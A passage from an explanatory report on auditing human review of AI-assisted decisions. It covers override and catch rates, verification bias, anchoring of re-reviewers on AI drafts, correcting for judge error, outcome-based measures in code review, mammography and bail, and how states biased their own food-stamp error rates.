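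On the same assumptions, the sample does show that prescribers overrode at least 72 per cent of the warnings that were right, however many of the accepted warnings were right. That is useful for reducing unjustified overrides, which was the purpose of the study. The assumption that the sample was typical is doubtful, though, because all 289 overrides came from prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney warnings. The review was also not blind, because the clinicians looked in the records for evidence to support the reason each prescriber had entered.

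Many studies of prescribing software concentrate on overridden alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies, in which the original researchers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts, reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates. The researchers judged 68 per cent of these overrides appropriate. That figure covers only the heaviest overriders and doesn't measure how often providers were wrong to accept an alert. By contrast, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* drew random cases from both overridden and accepted alerts.

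Checking some accepted cases isn't enough if the office ignores how few it checked. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. An abnormal scan corresponds to an override and a cancer to an AI error, so the share of cancers the scan detects corresponds to the catch rate.

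An analyst who used only the biopsied patients would find that the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the 100 people with abnormal scans would then have cancer, or 67 people, as would an eighth of the 400 people with normal scans, or 50 people. The scan would therefore have detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 per cent. The correction also raises the share of healthy people with a normal scan from 58 to 91 per cent.

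This is the same calculation as the agency's weighting, and medical researchers have often failed to make it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26 per cent had verification bias that the researchers had not recognized. A later review of 112 studies in major journals found the bias in 54 per cent.

The correction works only if the checked cases are typical of the others with the same result. Cronin and Vickers require that nothing except the test result influenced who had the biopsy. Doctors would break this condition if they chose patients with normal scans for biopsy because of worrying symptoms. An office would break it by re-reviewing the accepted decisions that had attracted complaints and treating them as typical. Choosing at random among cases with the same result avoids the problem.

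### Why better AI makes the audit more expensive

A catch rate is a share of errors, so its precision depends on how many errors the audit finds, and even a large audit can find very few. In Cronin and Vickers's example of a 500-patient study, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 normal scans would give a corrected detection rate of 77 per cent. Finding one would give 87 per cent and finding none would give 100, so a difference of one patient would change the rate by at least ten points.

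They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test, mostly people whose first result was high. In five samples from the same simulated population, the corrected values of a standard accuracy score (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, although the true value was 0.75. The correction removed most of the bias but left so much random variation that the estimates were about as precise as those from a study of only 100 people who all had the definitive test. Audits that concentrate heavily on suspicious cases face the same risk, because only a handful of errors may represent everything that reviewers accepted.

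Suppose an office wants to know whether its catch rate has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent. For a simple random sample containing n true errors, the standard error of the catch rate h is √(h(1 − h)/n). With 80 true errors in each period, the standard error is 4.5 points in the first period and 5.5 in the second, which gives about 7 points for the difference. A fall of 20 points is almost three times that, so a test at the 5 per cent level would detect it about four times in five. The office therefore needs roughly 80 true errors per period, and the number of cases it must re-review to find them depends on how often the AI is wrong.

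| AI error rate, E | Randomly sampled cases needed per period |
|---|---|
| 15% | 530 |
| 5% | 1,600 |
| 1% | 8,000 |
| 0.5% | 16,000 |

If two people each spend half an hour re-reviewing every case, 16,000 cases take 16,000 hours, or about a year's work for nine people. The appeals office handles only 12,000 appeals a year, so at an error rate of 0.5 per cent it couldn't find enough errors in a year even if it re-reviewed every file. As the AI improves, it therefore becomes harder to tell whether the people checking it are still doing so carefully.

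Stratified sampling, which draws separately from different groups of cases, can reduce the number of cases that need re-review. In the agency's audit, a simple random sample would have needed about 1,450 cases to estimate the catch rate as precisely as the 700 did. The reduction is large because reviewers overrode so few decisions that a simple random sample would contain hardly any overrides. It is smaller when reviewers catch most errors. With an error rate of 5 per cent, a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false-override rate of 1 per cent, sampling the two groups separately would reduce the 1,600 cases to about 1,350.

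The office can reduce the sample further by dividing the accepted decisions according to risk. Suppose errors are rare and the most difficult tenth of accepted cases contains four-fifths of the escaped errors. If the office draws 40 per cent of the accepted sample from that tenth and 60 per cent from the rest, it needs half as many accepted cases for the same precision. Together with separate sampling of overrides, this would reduce the 16,000 cases in the first period to about 7,000. That is still a large audit, and the reduction depends on guessing correctly where the errors are. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise, but it remains unbiased if the office draws randomly within each group and applies the right weights.

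An AI's own confidence, or a score from another model, can be used to guess which decisions are wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends every decision below a confidence threshold to an auditor and randomly spot-checks the others. The method counts an error found by a one-in-twenty spot check as twenty errors, and it adjusts the threshold as errors are found so that the share of errors that never reach the auditor approaches a chosen target. It works even if the confidence scores are poor, though the auditor then has to review more cases. The guarantee is weaker when errors are rare. With spot checks on one case in twenty, the theoretical bound on the distance from the target cannot fall below five percentage points until the AI has made at least 400 errors.

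The method also assumes that the auditor recognises and corrects every error they review, so it controls the share of errors that reach the auditor, not the share that a fallible auditor would catch. An office that wanted to measure how well its reviewers catch errors would still need a separate blind re-review of decisions they had checked.

Finding no errors is also weaker evidence than it may look. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, had a second model recheck 40 judgements, and it agreed with every one. The true rate of disagreement could still have been as high as about 7 per cent, so the result is far too imprecise to support an error rate of half a per cent. If an office found no errors in 500 accepted decisions, it could say with the same confidence only that fewer than about 0.6 per cent were wrong. Agreement between two models also doesn't rule out mistakes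 that both make, according to the paper.

### Re-reviewers who have seen the AI's answer

Giving re-reviewers the AI's draft and asking whether they agree with it can save money, but the draft may influence them as it influenced the first reviewer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this influence in an experiment whose main hypotheses and analysis they had registered in advance. They recruited 410 people online, who made more than 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston. For each excerpt, participants decided which themes from a list applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends.

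Some annotators worked without help. Others saw labels from a language model, either as text under the excerpt, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted answers on the form. Each person worked under only one condition. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. For the New York excerpts, the average overlap between these majority labels and GPT-4's suggestions was 40 per cent when people worked unaided and 81 to 87 per cent, depending on the display, when they saw the suggestions.

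Schroeder and colleagues then compared the models with both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model assigns wrong labels or misses right ones.

| Model | Score against people working unaided | Score against people shown that model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were identical in both columns, so the scores differed only because the people's labels had changed. For one theme, trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher concluded about the residents. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal motives for getting vaccinated when annotators worked unaided, with 4 instances in 200 excerpts. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels as text, the count was 19.

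The task was subjective and the unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements, but the experiment can't establish how many. An office would face the same uncertainty if its re-reviewers had seen a draft, because they could agree with it either because it was right or because it was persuasive. The override rate has the same ambiguity, which re-review was supposed to resolve. Referees who know benefits law might resist suggestions better than online workers labelling conversations. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for specialists generally, but an office would have to test it.

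The experiment also casts doubt on whether suggestions save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per New York excerpt unaided and between 66 and 91 seconds with suggestions, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference. Annotators with suggestions also felt more confident in their answers, so asking re-reviewers whether the draft had influenced them would be a poor substitute for hiding it.

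In the agency's audit, even moderate influence from the AI's drafts would change the conclusion. If re-reviewers who saw the drafts missed half of the 30 errors in the accepted sample, the agency would estimate that 288 errors had escaped instead of 576. Its estimate of the AI's error rate would fall from 9.2 to 6.3 per cent, and its estimate of the catch rate would rise from 37 to 54 per cent. If re-reviewers deferred to the AI as much as the original reviewers did, they might find almost no escaped errors, and the estimated catch rate would approach 100 per cent.

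Showing the second reviewers the first reviewer's decision would cause a similar problem. They would tend to agree that accepted drafts were right and overridden drafts were wrong, which would make the first reviewers look better at both accepting and overriding drafts.

### When the judges disagree or make mistakes

Blind judges make mistakes too, and some of their disagreements arise from unclear instructions about what to judge. An opinion piece in the Hindustan Times describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because its rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. A third judge can settle that case, but the office also needs to decide whether omissions count as errors and apply that rule to every case already judged.

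Agreement between judges is a useful check if the office measures it properly. When errors are rare, two judges can agree on nearly everything without any skill. If each flags a random 2 per cent of cases as errors, they will agree on 96 per cent of cases, almost always because both let the decision pass. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Cho and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.93 for their judgements of kidney warnings. Among the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, those that reported kappa had values from 0.79 to 0.97.

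Those kappa values show that the judges applied their criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were right, since judges who share a mistaken view can still agree with each other. These judges also knew that a prescriber had overridden the alert, and often knew why, so they may have agreed partly because they had seen the same explanation.

Using two judges, and a third to settle disagreements, removes many individual mistakes. Suppose each judge mistakes 5 per cent of correct decisions for errors and recognizes 90 per cent of real errors. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the panel will wrongly flag 0.7 per cent of correct decisions and recognize 97 per cent of real errors. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because a confusing file is likely to mislead more than one judge.

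The judges' remaining mistakes distort low error rates far more than high ones. Suppose that judges recognize 90 per cent of real errors and wrongly flag 3 per cent of correct decisions. If 20 per cent of decisions are wrong, they will flag 20.4 per cent, which is very close. If 1 per cent are wrong, they will flag 3.9 per cent, nearly four times the true figure. About three-quarters of those flagged decisions would actually be correct, because there are 99 correct decisions for every wrong one.

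Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed how to correct for this in medical screening, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Let p be the share of decisions that the judges flag, s the share of real errors that they recognize and w the share of correct decisions that they wrongly flag. The true error rate, t, is then

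t = (p − w) / (s − w)

In the example, p is 3.87 per cent before rounding. Subtracting the 3 per cent false-flag rate leaves 0.87 percentage points, and dividing that by 0.87 (0.90 − 0.03) gives the true error rate of 1 per cent. This is the earlier formula for the override rate, solved for the error rate, with the judges in place of the reviewers.

The table applies the correction separately to the accepted and overridden samples in the agency's audit, assuming that judges recognize 90 per cent of real errors in both.

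| Correct decisions wrongly flagged, w | Escape rate | AI error rate, E | Catch rate, h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.4% | 10.2% | 37% |
| 1% | 5.4% | 9.2% | 41% |
| 3% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 53% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 77% |

The same 30 flagged cases among 500 accepted decisions could therefore mean that reviewers miss most errors or that they catch about three-quarters of them. If judges miss real errors at the same rate in both samples, the catch rate doesn't change, as the first row shows, because caught and escaped errors fall in the same proportion. Wrong flags matter much more because they count correct acceptances, which are numerous, as escaped errors. An office that can add only one safeguard should have additional judges do a blind re-review of every accepted case that the first judges flagged.

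The correction requires good estimates of s and w, and these estimates have errors of their own. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3 per cent, and the correction reduces this to 2.4 per cent. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the study used to establish the test's false-positive rate, which included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. An office that tested its judges on only 32 correct decisions would have a similarly uncertain corrected error rate.

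To estimate s and w, the office can add cases with known answers to the judges' queue. Feng, Chen and colleagues did this in *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), at a factory where machine-learning detectors use sound to check newly built refrigerator compressors for faults. An experienced inspector rechecked 1,161 compressors, including a random sample of those the detectors had passed. The inspector judged 26 of 195 passed compressors (13.3 per cent) to be faulty or in need of another test, which suggested that the detectors were missing many faults.

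The researchers then gave the inspector 50 difficult recordings, half of them from compressors with deliberately created faults. The inspector called some recordings undecidable and, among the rest, recognized 19 of 21 faulty compressors but wrongly rejected 11 of 19 sound ones. That false-alarm rate of 58 per cent could not apply to ordinary compressors, since the inspector had flagged only 13.3 per cent of the passed sample. Feng and colleagues therefore assumed a rate of 5 to 10 per cent for the passed compressors, which gave a corrected share of faults among them of 4 to 10 per cent. The estimated number of missed faults thus depends heavily on a false-alarm rate that nobody had measured on ordinary compressors.

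## Measuring the error rate by what happened afterwards

An office can also judge its decisions by later events, such as whether a borrower repaid or a court reversed a ruling. This can expose errors that no re-reviewer could have found in the file, but it also counts some sensible decisions as wrong. A lender who approves 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, will see about five defaults even if every approval was reasonable. Reviewers couldn't have caught those five, so the measured catch rate may be low even if they were careful.

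Follow-up mostly finds the errors that reviewers missed. When a reviewer catches a bad decision, it never takes effect, so there is usually no outcome to observe. To calculate the AI's error rate, the office also has to count the errors that reviewers caught, using some other method.

### Reverted software changes

Software companies keep a record of outcomes with little effort. A developer proposes a change to the code in a pull request, a colleague usually reviews it, and someone then merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble, a developer can undo it with another change, called a revert.

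*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. Developers directed the AI and submitted its work, so a faulty change could have come from a mistake by either.

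| Share of pull requests with this result | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People were checking less by these measures, yet reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, a developer's reverts had grown 1.4-fold and their total pull requests 1.8-fold. They also counted bug fixes that the same developer opened in the same repository within a week of a merge. Bug fixes were more common after AI-authored changes, but new features were too, by nearly the same margin, so those developers were probably busier overall.

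This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. If thinner review had let through many changes that crashed the product, reverts would probably have jumped. But a revert happens only if somebody notices the fault and undoes the change instead of patching it. The revert rate is therefore roughly the share of changes with faults that review missed, multiplied by the share of those changes that developers revert. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes have such faults and developers revert half of them, which gives a revert rate of 2 per cent. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 80 but developers revert only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2 per cent.

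People who read less code may well notice fewer faults. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46 per cent for changes that did not. Better or wordier code may explain some of this, but the fall is still a reason to doubt that developers notice the same share of faults as before.

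He and colleagues add that reverts and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also warn that rapid growth dilutes the revert rate. One reason is that some of a month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes to undo.

The study's closest measure to an override rate is the share of pull requests left unmerged, which rose from 9 to 15 per cent. This share includes work that developers abandoned themselves. The share of pull requests with a written human comment almost halved, even though more rejections and slightly fewer reverts would, at face value, suggest that review had become stricter and better.

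### Cancers found between screening rounds

Breast screening has better records of outcomes, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a woman's clear screening result and her next scheduled screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls the rate of these cancers a key indicator of a programme's quality.

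The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that software in the AI group sorted examinations by risk, sending those at low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those at high risk to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent in the AI group and that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group.

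Finding more cancers doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer harmful ones, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness. Interval cancers are a more direct test. Their rate was 12 per cent lower with AI support, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and the interval-cancer result is stronger evidence that it was no worse than that it was better. Even so, human checking fell by almost half with no sign that more cancers were being missed. Few organisations have evidence this good, though it applies to one way of using AI in one country's programme.

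The interval-cancer rate resembles an escape rate, since it counts cancers that got past both the AI and the radiologists. It can't show which of them was at fault. The AI may have rated a scan as low-risk, or it may have marked the cancer and a radiologist may have dismissed the mark. Researchers would need the AI's stored result for every interval cancer to tell these cases apart.

Some interval cancers were not reading errors, because they grew after the screening or left no visible trace on the scan. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists re-read the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancers. They sorted the scans into true negatives, scans with minimal signs, and false negatives, where the original readers should have caught the cancer. Unlike blind re-reviewers, these radiologists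 knew that every woman had developed cancer, which may have made faint signs look more obvious.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

In screening, researchers can usually find out whether a decision was right, whichever way it went. Women whom radiologists recall have further tests, and cancers in the others tend to show up later. In many other settings, one of the two possible decisions prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as an example. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant.

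Suppose an algorithm makes recommendations to a judge in 1,000 bail cases. The court counts a release as wrong if the defendant misses a hearing or commits a new offence, and a detention as wrong if the defendant would have done neither.

| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Cases | What the court learns about the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Releases | 600 | Wrong in 60 cases |
| Release | Detains (override) | 100 | Nothing |
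| Detain | Releases (override) | 150 | Wrong in 120 cases |
| Detain | Detains | 150 | Nothing |

The judge overrode 25 per cent of the recommendations. The court knows of 180 errors among the 750 defendants whom the judge released, but the algorithm could have been right about all of the other 250, or wrong about all of them. Its error rate is therefore somewhere between 18 and 43 per cent, which is anywhere from 7 points below the override rate to 18 points above it, so the court can't be sure whether the judge overrode too often or too rarely. An analyst who ignored the other 250 would calculate an error rate of 24 per cent and might conclude that overrides and errors nearly matched.

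Whether anyone can test an override depends on its direction. When a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, the defendant's later behaviour is evidence about both the judge and the algorithm. When the judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, there is no such evidence. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a lending company he once advised. He could check whether borrowers repaid loans that an officer approved against the AI's advice, but there was no repayment record when an officer refused a loan the AI would have approved. Where an AI mostly approves applications or writes code, most overrides are refusals, so follow-up can test hardly any of them.

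Judges notice things that the records omit, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If they use that information well, the defendants they detain are riskier than released defendants with similar records, so the court can't assume that the two groups would have behaved alike. The correction for verification bias fails here for the same reason, but blind re-review of a random sample still works.

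### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed testing an algorithm by using the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. A lenient judge's cases include outcomes for many defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, the two judges see similar defendants, and researchers can use the lenient judge's cases to test how the algorithm would have done at the stricter judge's release rate.

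Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each handle 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, 90 of whom misbehave, and the strict judge releases 800, 75 of whom misbehave. Researchers have the algorithm rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and imagine detaining the riskiest 100. If 35 of those 100 misbehaved, then 55 of the remaining 800 did. The algorithm would have released as many people as the strict judge, but 20 fewer of them would have misbehaved.

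This comparison assumes, among other things, that lenient judges don't get easier cases. If they do, the algorithm will look better than it is. The researchers must also leave the lenient judge's own 100 detentions in place, because they don't know how those defendants would have behaved, so the result tests the algorithm alone only if it would have detained the same 100 people. The method can't evaluate release rates higher than the most lenient judge's, and it works poorly if that judge has decided few cases. D'Amour also notes that failures and refusals can harm different parties. A default costs the lender money, while a mistaken refusal mainly hurts the applicant.

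### What such comparisons found about overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed related methods to test whether judges in an American city improved on a predictive algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 per cent did better. Most of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

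Overrides that are no better than random make decisions worse if the algorithm is right more than half the time. Suppose it is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and judges override 20 recommendations at random. On average, they correct 4 errors and reverse 16 correct recommendations, which leaves 32 wrong decisions. If they override only 10, they correct 2 errors and reverse 8 correct ones, which leaves 26 wrong decisions.

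A falling override rate can therefore improve decisions even if the algorithm has not changed, whether judges override less because they trust the algorithm more or because they have stopped reading the files. In this example, the escape rate rises from 16 to 18 per cent, so an office that tracked only escapes would think decisions had got worse. When there are only two possible answers, overriding reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are right. A court that discouraged all overrides would also lose the good ones, including those of the judges who outperform the algorithm.

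Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found something similar among hiring managers at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced a job test that sorted applicants into high, middle and low groups. The test was not an AI system in today's sense, and managers could still choose whom to hire. They made an exception when, for example, they hired someone from the middle group while a high scorer who had applied went unhired. New hires stayed about 15 per cent longer once firms used the test, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. But among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

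The firms never learned how long the rejected high scorers would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with different exception rates instead of judging each exception. Managers who make many exceptions seem to make too many, but a particular exception may still have been wise.

Both studies use a single outcome to evaluate overrides. A manager might choose a more productive worker who will leave sooner, although Hoffman and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain their result. A single outcome suits bail better because, as Angelova and colleagues point out, bail judges are legally supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. A benefits referee has more to consider. If a referee rewrites a correct but incomprehensible denial so that the claimant can understand it, court reversals will not reflect the benefit, and the extra time will look wasted.

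Judges may also change how often they override for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright's results suggest that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge, who might find it easier to defend a release that went badly if the algorithm had recommended it.

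### Withholding advice at random

Researchers can give a judge advice in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest, instead of relying on differences between judges. Kosuke Imai and co-authors ran such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first in a real court. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a fixed formula that scores risk from a defendant's age and criminal history. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the defendant without a deposit.

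Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 of the cases. They could calculate the recommendation for every case, so they could also see how often the judge's decision differed from it when the judge hadn't seen it.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the formula | 69.9% | 75.5% |
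| More lenient than the formula | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Stricter than the formula | 9.4% | 7.4% |

In this trial, the judge overrode 24.5 per cent of the recommendations shown, but would have disagreed with about 30 per cent without seeing them. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show how much the advice influenced the judge. Seeing the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 points and didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

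The trial assigned cases at random, so it could compare accuracy despite the missing outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and an unknown number, M, would misbehave if released. Random assignment makes M about the same in both groups. Without advice, the judge detains 300 defendants, and 100 of those released misbehave. The other M − 100 who would have misbehaved must be in detention, so the judge has wrongly detained 300 − (M − 100), or 400 − M. With advice, the judge detains 280 and 105 of those released misbehave, so the wrongful detentions number 385 − M. M cancels out when researchers subtract one total from the other, which shows that advice has prevented 15 wrongful detentions. It has also added 5 wrongful releases.

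This subtraction gives the effect of the advice, not the error rate of either group. Comparing the formula alone with the judge is harder, because the formula alone didn't decide bail for any defendant in the trial. Where the two agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the difference between them. The uncertainty comes from the defendants whom the formula would have released but the judge did not, who made up 9.4 per cent of cases when judges decided without advice. In each of these cases either the formula or the judge was wrong, and moving an error from one to the other changes the difference between their totals by two. The difference between their error rates could therefore vary by up to 19 points.

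Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed this range by combining data from both groups. They concluded that the formula alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. They reached the same conclusion about Llama 3, an older language model, which they gave the same facts about each defendant. The judge's disagreements with the formula therefore seem to have been more useful than those of most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, though the trial took place in a single county and tested a different tool, and the analysis used only part of the eventual data.

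The method assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation, since that knowledge might change their behaviour. A judge who sees the scores in half of cases might also learn to anticipate them in the other half, which would make the advice seem less influential than it is. The judge's decision also doesn't always determine whether a defendant goes free. *Triage Score* (2026), a study of a similar trial in Utah, points out that some defendants pay cash bail, while others stay in jail because of separate charges, an immigration case or a psychiatric evaluation. Someone who was in jail all along may therefore appear in the data as a successful release.

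### When the model changes before the outcome arrives

Outcomes can take so long to arrive that they give the error rate of a model no longer in use. Suppose an office needs 12 months to learn whether a decision was right and replaces its AI model every three months. When the outcomes of this January's decisions arrive next January, the office will learn how often its first model was wrong, but it will already be starting on its fifth.

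An office knows its override rate immediately but may wait a year for its error rate, so it may compare today's override rate with an older error rate. Suppose the old model was wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers overrode 8 per cent of its decisions, while the new one is wrong 4 per cent of the time and reviewers override 3 per cent. The gap has narrowed from 2 points to 1. But if the newest available error rate is still the old model's, an office that compared it with today's override rate would calculate a gap of 7 points and conclude that its reviewers had stopped paying attention. To avoid this, the office should record which model made each decision and compare errors and overrides for the same decisions, even if it has to wait a year to calculate the gap.

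Counting errors before all the outcomes are known causes the opposite mistake. If errors are discovered evenly over 12 months, only a quarter of the errors in decisions made three months ago will have been found. An AI with a constant error rate of 8 per cent would appear to have improved to 2 per cent. If overrides had also fallen, the office would think that reviewers were right to trust the AI more. The office should follow every group of decisions for the same length of time before comparing them.

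A shorter follow-up period gives quicker answers but misses failures that take longer to appear. He et al. used windows of 7 and 14 days, which would catch a change that broke the product at once, but not code that became a burden a year later. Even with monthly data, they couldn't separate the effects of the three Claude models released during their study, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. The company's records didn't show which model a developer had used, and each release coincided with a steep rise in AI use. In a test, an invented release date in August 2025 appeared to affect output as much as the real ones.

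An office can estimate a new model's error rate sooner by running the model on old cases with known outcomes. D'Amour notes that this works for an AI but not for people, because nobody can observe how an officer would have decided the same case under different conditions. Some old cases will still have missing outcomes, and the model may look more accurate than it is if its training data included the cases used to test it. Since no reviewer saw the new model's answers to those cases, the office also can't learn from this test how many of the model's errors reviewers would catch. To measure that, it needs blind re-review of recent decisions.

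## Keeping the error measure independent

An error rate is a useful check on reviewers only if whoever measures it would not make the same mistakes as the AI and its reviewers, and has no reason to underreport errors. Hiding the earlier answers from re-reviewers keeps them from anchoring on those answers, but they may still make the same mistakes or have a reason to underreport errors.

Suppose the appeals office's referees wrongly believe that severance pay always disqualifies a claimant, and the AI has learned the same rule from their past decisions. The AI drafts wrongful denials and the referees accept them. If the same referees re-review those cases blind a year later, they will deny the claims again, and the office will count the drafts as correct. Reviewers from outside the office are more likely to catch the mistake, if they didn't learn the rule from the same training.

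A unit that chooses its own audit sample can lower its measured error rate without changing any of its judgements. In the agency's audit, re-reviewers found 30 errors among 500 accepted decisions, or 6 per cent. If the unit had withdrawn 15 of those 30 cases as incomplete, the rate would have been 15 in 485, or 3.1 per cent. It is safer for an outsider to draw the sample, keep the list of sampled cases and ask for a reason whenever one goes missing.

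The file can also contain the AI's mistakes. If software summarises a hearing and leaves out the claimant's statement that she was dismissed, a draft that treats her as having resigned will match the summary. Anyone who re-reviews the case from the summary will probably agree with the draft. Re-reviewers therefore need the recording and the documents as the claimant submitted them, so the office has to keep both.

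### How states biased their own error rates

The error rate for American food stamps is a well-documented example of a biased error measure, though human caseworkers, not AI, made most of the decisions. Under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), states decide which low-income households qualify for help with food and how much they receive. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) re-reviews about half of them, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. The resulting error rate is the share of benefit money overpaid or underpaid, excluding small errors. In the 2013 fiscal year the national rate fell for the seventh year in a row, to a record low of 3.2 per cent.

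In 2015, the USDA's inspector general (USDA OIG) published a review of how eight states had arrived at their figures. In all eight, consultants, state committees or both had worked to reduce or remove the errors that state reviewers found before the state reported them. When reviewers found an error, they kept looking, for example by asking for more payslips than usual in case a longer average brought the household's income closer to the caseworker's figure. In one case, a reviewer found a $164 overpayment. A consultant suggested averaging child support over a longer period and asking the recipient about unreported childcare costs, and the error shrank to $84.

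The extra evidence may have been genuine, but reviewers looked for it only in cases where they had found an error. This biased the error rate downward, because the evidence could remove errors from those cases but couldn't reveal any in the cases they had passed. One state sent 53 error cases to a committee, which reduced or removed the errors in 16 of them, and the state's reported error rate fell from 3.45 to 2.91 per cent.

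Seven of the states had hired a consultant, and their reported rates fell by an average of 55 per cent between the year before and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38 to 1.11 per cent. USDA's Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the programme, objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. The inspector general replied that there was no evidence that training or better computer systems explained such sudden drops. But the comparison is weak evidence of the effect's size, because states may have hired consultants after unusually bad years, and in 2012 USDA raised the threshold for counting an error from $25 to $50. The case notes and the admissions that followed are better evidence of what reviewers were doing.

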